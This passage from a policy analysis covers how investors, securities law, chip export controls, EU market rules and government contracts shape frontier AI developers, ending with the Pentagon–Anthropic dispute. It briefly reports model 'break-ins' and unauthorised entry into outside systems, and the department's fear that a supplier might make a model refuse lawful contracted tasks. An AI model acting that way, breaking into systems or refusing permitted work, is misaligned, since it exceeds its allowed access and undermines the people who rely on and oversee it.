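If investors pay less for a company because of its warnings, managers have a reason to remove the dangers it warns about. Palihapitiya expected investors to pay less if the safety claims were true. But Hürriyet Daily News reported that Brad Gerstner, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, saw "huge appetite" for the leading AI companies.

Gerstner's prediction fits the result better. Anthropic sold its shares above its target range, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that around half of institutional accounts received none. Technology shares were falling at the time, with the Nasdaq down more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU.

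Strong demand doesn't rule out a discount for the risks disclosed, however. Anthropic set its price range after investors had read the warnings, so the range may already have allowed for them. If buyers thought the shares were worth $92 without the risk of an accident that destroyed the company, and put that risk at 10%, they would have paid about $83. On the first day, the shares traded between about $97 and $115, a spread twice the size of that $9 discount. Isolating the discount would require a comparison with a similar company that had issued no such warnings.

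Investors seem to price risks they can compare across companies. Before the filing, analysts at PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on its dependence on suppliers and on who would control it. They expected a lasting discount in the offer price unless the prospectus contained a credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029. No specific plan would let Anthropic remove a warning about extinction in the same way.

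Investors may penalise caution. Hindustan Times reported that the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value on September 14 and 15, just after Amodei called for a slower pace. It recovered after he and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less, though enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question for investors is what "model misbehavior" means for AI companies' ability to scale.

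Any later discount will also put little pressure on Anthropic. The Irish Times reports that the company had about $230 billion in cash after the offering and indicated that it probably wouldn't sell more equity for the foreseeable future.

### How managers prepare for lawsuits

Drafting a disclosure could also improve safety. Someone had to find out which uses of Anthropic's models were monitored before its lawyers could state that some weren't. Directors and the banks selling the shares also have reason to ask about this, because they can be sued over errors in the prospectus and their main defence is that they investigated properly.

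Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, can also make directors liable if they ignore clear warnings about a risk central to the business, although shareholders rarely win these cases. The mining companies discussed earlier had fewer injuries after their managers had to certify safety records that were already public.

There is only circumstantial evidence that preparing a prospectus changed Anthropic's safety practices. The company suspended some hacking tests and risky training in August, while the SEC was reviewing its draft, but the break-ins were reason enough to do that. Internal records could provide stronger evidence. If they show that Anthropic's lawyers asked about gaps in monitoring in June and its engineers closed them by September, before any incident had exposed them, preparing the prospectus probably contributed to the change. If the lawyers only added a sentence about the gaps,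 the disclosure protected the company but did not improve safety.

### How outsiders use the admissions

A company can't easily dismiss warnings in its own prospectus as alarmism. In November, officials from five states asked Anthropic how it could warn of catastrophe and still list its shares. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, an article in The New Republic by a writer from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, draws on less dramatic passages from the prospectus. In these, Anthropic admitted that regular use could have effects on mental health and cognitive development that "are not yet fully understood", and that some abilities may be discovered only after a model's release. The article discusses these admissions alongside Anthropic's plan to win business customers through individuals who first try Claude on their own.

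The admissions may matter more in court. Someone who sues over an injury often has to show that the company could have foreseen it, and a signed warning is good evidence that it could. California's suit against OpenAI already relies on OpenAI's own safety findings. So a warning that protects Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits could help other people sue it. So far, the visible results are articles and letters, and none has demonstrably changed how Anthropic trains or tests a model.

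### Extending the duty to private companies

Strauss and O'Reilly want companies that raise money on OpenAI's scale to disclose as much as listed ones. They blame the 2012 JOBS Act for letting companies have more shareholders before they must report. They would count the investors behind each pooled investment vehicle, narrow the exemption for employees who own shares, and cap how much a company can raise privately before reporting duties begin. They name no figure for the cap, but OpenAI's $122 billion round would have been about twelve times a cap of $10 billion. OpenAI could then no longer avoid reporting duties by postponing its listing.

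They also complain that listed companies disclose "only platitudes", which is the main objection to their own plan. If OpenAI's lawyers copied Anthropic's 93 pages, the public would learn little about OpenAI. thezvi thinks most of any such prospectus is repetitive boilerplate that nobody will read, but that the parts that matter still deserve attention.

Strauss and O'Reilly propose that the SEC define which AI incidents companies must report, and that it prosecute false claims. The incidents would include major outages, systemic model failures and important changes to safety guardrails. If Anthropic had been a listed company under such a rule, it might have had to report dropping its pledge to pause. They would model the reports on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyberattacks, which gives a company four business days to report an attack after deciding that it is material.

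The weakness is that the company makes that decision. The mining law avoided this problem by making companies report every imminent danger order, however small its effect on profits. An AI rule could likewise require companies to report every time a model enters an outside system without permission. It could also require annual figures for monitoring coverage and safety spending, which a company can't copy from a competitor's filing.

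## Trade rules and public purchasing: export controls, market access and government contracts

Governments can influence AI developers without waiting for investors to react to a filing, by controlling which chips and models cross their borders and what their own departments buy. A government can deny chips to every developer in a rival country, or it can offer chips or customers to any company that meets its conditions. Both approaches can change how fast developers scale, but only the second rewards responsible conduct, because a developer that can't get chips however it behaves gains nothing by being careful.

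### Denying chips to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, says the aim is to limit China's ability to buy or make chips with military value. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that fell just below the limits. The US tightened the limits in October 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips, mostly weaker ones designed to fall below the limits, legally reached China in 2024. In December 2024 the US expanded its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

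President Trump partly reversed this policy in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra (2026) reports. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets them decide case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

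- shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of shipments to US customers
- US customers won't have to wait longer for their orders
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent US laboratory will check the chips' performance.

None of these conditions concerns how the buyer tests the models it trains.

The US approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing limited imports because it wants companies to use Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia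 stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The number of H200s in China therefore depends partly on Chinese import policy and doesn't measure the effect of US export controls alone.

That month, the US also restricted remote access to chips. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

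Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 such chips could do the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from August 2025, in about four and a half months. They would need more than 50 years to train xAI's Grok 4, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is right. The threshold therefore allows training of small, efficient models but not the largest training runs. The rule may also face a legal challenge, because the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests the bureau doubted it already had the authority.

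### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mainly because they count different things. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's separate data on who owns the chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| China's share | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones |
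| About 10% | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including those China made |
| About 12.5% | All the computing power China can use, including smuggled chips and capacity rented through the cloud |

Even the highest estimate is far below the United States' share, which Epoch AI puts at 72%. Smuggling makes up much of the difference between the estimates. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add computing power equal to about 90% of that median.

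The controls have had a clearer effect on China's chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues on similar grounds for keeping the controls. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued against the controls because keeping American chips out of China could help his Chinese competitors.

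Export controls may move scaling to other countries instead of reducing it. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, developers elsewhere will get the chips and can scale faster.

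### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. By AISI's estimate, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months for most of 2025.

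Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further, concluding that the performance gap between the US and China "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). By March, Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7%. But a small difference in scores can take months to close, and it may hide larger gaps in particular skills. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, to be far behind the best US models at hacking.

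Some people conclude that a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to become more efficient. Epoch AI's figures offer limited support for this.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 138.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |

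DeepSeek matched Grok 3 with about one-hundredth of the training compute. But OpenAI, which could buy all the US chips it could afford, released a similarly efficient model in the same month. Training methods were improving everywhere, so DeepSeek might have made the same progress without the export controls.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also complicates the comparison. A Chinese developer that distils US models benefits from the computing power used to train them, so the gap can narrow even if the controls work perfectly. The controls changed several times, and buyers could stockpile chips before each change.

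The remote-access rule gives researchers a better comparison. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so researchers could compare Chinese developers that rent a lot of computing power abroad with those that mostly use chips at home, before and after that date. They would still have only a handful of developers to compare, and would need to know how much computing power each one rents.

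### Trading chips for security

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which tied buyers' access to chips to their security. The US and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced a limit equal to about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely barred from buying them. Companies could exceed a country's limit if they met US standards for protecting their data centres against hackers, intruders and disloyal staff. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

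Such an offer could be worth a lot. Suppose a cloud company wants 100,000 chips in a country where it would otherwise be allowed 50,000, and each chip earns $5,000 of profit a year. Meeting the security standards would earn it another $250 million a year, so it would be willing to spend $30 million on guards, staff checks and better networks. But the offer would reward security rather than testing, and a developer could still train a dangerous model in a well-guarded data centre.

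The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and US allies had protested. Officials argued that the rule would stifle innovation and offend countries it treated as second-class partners. The administration formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Because nobody enforced the rule, there is no evidence of whether it would have improved security.

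Some later chip deals kept security conditions without the worldwide system. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. The November 2026 rule makes suppliers check who will use their chips. If a data centre refuses to say, the supplier must assume that the data centre plans a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with US headquarters if their suppliers report the shipments, so it favours companies more for their nationality than for their conduct.

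A future chip deal could also require buyers to let outsiders test their models. But US developers don't need an export licence to use chips at home, so such a condition would affect OpenAI or Anthropic only when they built data centres abroad.

### Access to European customers

Europe designs few advanced AI chips, but it has many customers for AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can fine developers, order them to reduce a serious risk, or order them to restrict a model's availability in the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Before issuing an order, it can hold talks with the developer and make any resulting safety promises legally binding.

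Suppose a developer earns 15% of its $20 billion yearly revenue in the EU. An EU ban on its models would cost it $250 million of revenue a month, about four times the $60 million that the developer in the testing example saves by not testing. But the developer could still train its next model and use it internally, so the ban would slow its scaling only by reducing its income.

These powers are too new to show how developers respond to them. The table shows how four companies adapted to earlier European rules.

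| Company | What it did in Europe | The law at issue | What it did elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Added an age check in Italy and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data | Privacy | Let all users keep their chats out of training |
| Google, 2023 | Launched its Bard chatbot about two months later than in most countries | Privacy | Launched without waiting |
| Meta, 2024 | Withheld its image-reading Llama models from EU companies and developers | Mainly privacy | Released them |
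| Apple, 2024–25 | Delayed its AI features on iPhones by about five months | Competition | Launched them first in the US |

Developers clearly will delay, withhold or adapt products for Europe, but none of these cases involved tests for catastrophic risk. Companies that want looser rules also have a reason to blame the law for delays with other causes. A researcher could estimate the law's effect by comparing launch dates in the EU with those in Switzerland, which has similar customers but different rules.

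OpenAI's response is the only one of the four that spread partly beyond Europe. Legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, in which companies apply European rules worldwide when that is cheaper than maintaining two versions. Suppose a safeguard makes a model refuse more requests, which costs the developer $100 million of profit worldwide, including $15 million in Europe. If a separate European version costs $20 million, the developer can apply the safeguard only in Europe and lose $35 million instead of $100 million.

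If a developer changes its main training run to meet European rules, it can't confine the change to Europe without training a second model, so such changes are more likely to spread. Whether European tests help users elsewhere depends on when the developer runs them. If it tests the model before releasing it anywhere, users everywhere benefit from any fault it fixes. But if it releases the model in the US first, Americans may use it for several months before those tests are done. European regulators who want worldwide benefits should therefore demand the results before the first release anywhere, though they could enforce that only against developers that also want to sell in Europe.

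### A border charge for untested models

The EU's carbon border charge gives importers another reason to meet European standards. It applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and the EU is phasing in payments for goods imported from 2026. Importers pay for the greenhouse gases emitted in making the product, at a price linked to what European producers pay, and can deduct any carbon price paid abroad. Once the charge is fully in force, an importer of 1,000 tonnes of steel would owe €160,000 if making each tonne of steel caused two tonnes of emissions and the price was €80 per tonne of emissions. If the producer had paid €20 per tonne of emissions at home, the importer would owe €120,000.

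An AI version could charge developers for selling models in Europe that haven't passed certain tests. At a rate of 6%, a developer with $1 billion of European sales would pay $60 million, enough to remove its gain from skipping tests in the earlier example. A developer with $200 million of European sales would pay the same amount only if the rate were 30%. A charge based on sales would therefore do little to deter a developer with few European customers, even if its model were dangerous.

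Another weakness is that a steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can sell its clean steel in Europe and the rest elsewhere, without cutting its total emissions. Similarly, an AI developer could sell only its tested models in Europe. The EU would also have to decide how much harm an untested model is likely to do, which is much harder than measuring a steel plant's emissions.

The charge would also have to comply with trade law. The EU's agreements with Britain and Japan ban customs duties on electronic transmissions, so the EU would need to charge European developers too. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services generally forbids members from treating one member's services worse than similar services from another. It also forbids them from favouring domestic services in sectors they have agreed to open. Governments can make exceptions to protect life or safety, but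 not if they discriminate arbitrarily between countries.

The US once banned shrimp from countries that didn't require fishing boats to protect sea turtles in essentially the same way as it did. In 1998, the WTO's appeals judges accepted the aim but ruled that the US had applied the ban unfairly. The US then agreed to accept other programmes that worked equally well, and won a second case in 2001. An AI charge would similarly be easier to defend against a legal challenge if the EU accepted foreign tests that were just as effective as its own, rather than only certificates from European laboratories.

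The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing. The EU may have more to fear from US retaliation than from a WTO ruling. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to US companies. The US could therefore use its control over chip exports to press the EU to weaken its conditions for market access.

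Trade agreements also limit how closely regulators can inspect a model. The agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada forbids governments to make access to source code a condition of selling software, but lets regulators demand it for a specific investigation. The EU's agreement with Britain contains a similar ban with exceptions. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for source code when it evaluates a model. Requiring every developer to hand over its code before entering the market would be much riskier legally. Testers usually only need to use the model, perhaps with some safeguards switched off, so an AI border charge could avoid most of this problem. It remains unclear whether a model's weights count as source code.

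### Governments as customers

A government can reward safeguards without regulating the whole market if it buys only from suppliers that have them. US agencies, for instance, generally require cloud services to pass a security review called FedRAMP. Unlike a private client, a government may also care about harm to people outside the contract, so it has a reason to pay for tests that protect them.

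However, the contract has to be large enough for the supplier's profit to cover the $60 million cost of testing. At a 20% profit margin, that takes a $300 million contract. Several agencies could reach that sum together by accepting the same test results. They would also need to require the supplier's public models to pass, because otherwise it could build a safer version for the government and leave the rest unchanged.

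Government purchasing can also weaken safeguards. A military customer may want a model with fewer restrictions than the public version, and Anthropic already offers US security agencies versions of Claude that refuse fewer requests involving classified material. A developer that won't loosen its restrictions further may lose the contract to a more permissive competitor.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

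Anthropic won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. They later disagreed over whether the department could use Claude for any lawful purpose, because Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the administration declared it a supply chain risk. The department began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it on department work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break.

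Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views, had misused a national-security law, and had avoided the normal process for cancelling contracts. The department said it needed a reliable supplier. It feared that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered lawful and covered by the contract.

The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". Lin wrote that the government wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

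On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The ruling let the department keep excluding Claude but did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

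Losing the contract itself would hardly affect Anthropic. Even if the whole $200 million had been paid in one year, it would have been about 0.3% of the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. The ban on contractors could cost Anthropic more, since some may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of their military work. But Anthropic may also have gained customers who approved of its refusal.

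The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not how Anthropic tested it, so it is poor evidence that governments punish safety testing. But the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, which could worry other developers, since most train their models to refuse some requests. A developer that hopes for military contracts now has a reason to build in fewer restrictions or disclose less about them.

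The department's concern is reasonable too, because a military unit can't depend on software that its supplier may change without warning. A better contract could list what the model will refuse, specify the version the department uses, and require notice and independent tests before any update. The department would then know about a supplier's restrictions before signing, and could still reject the supplier if it disliked them. It could also agree not to treat a listed refusal as a supply chain risk, so that a developer that disagreed with it over two uses would lose that contract but keep its business with military contractors.
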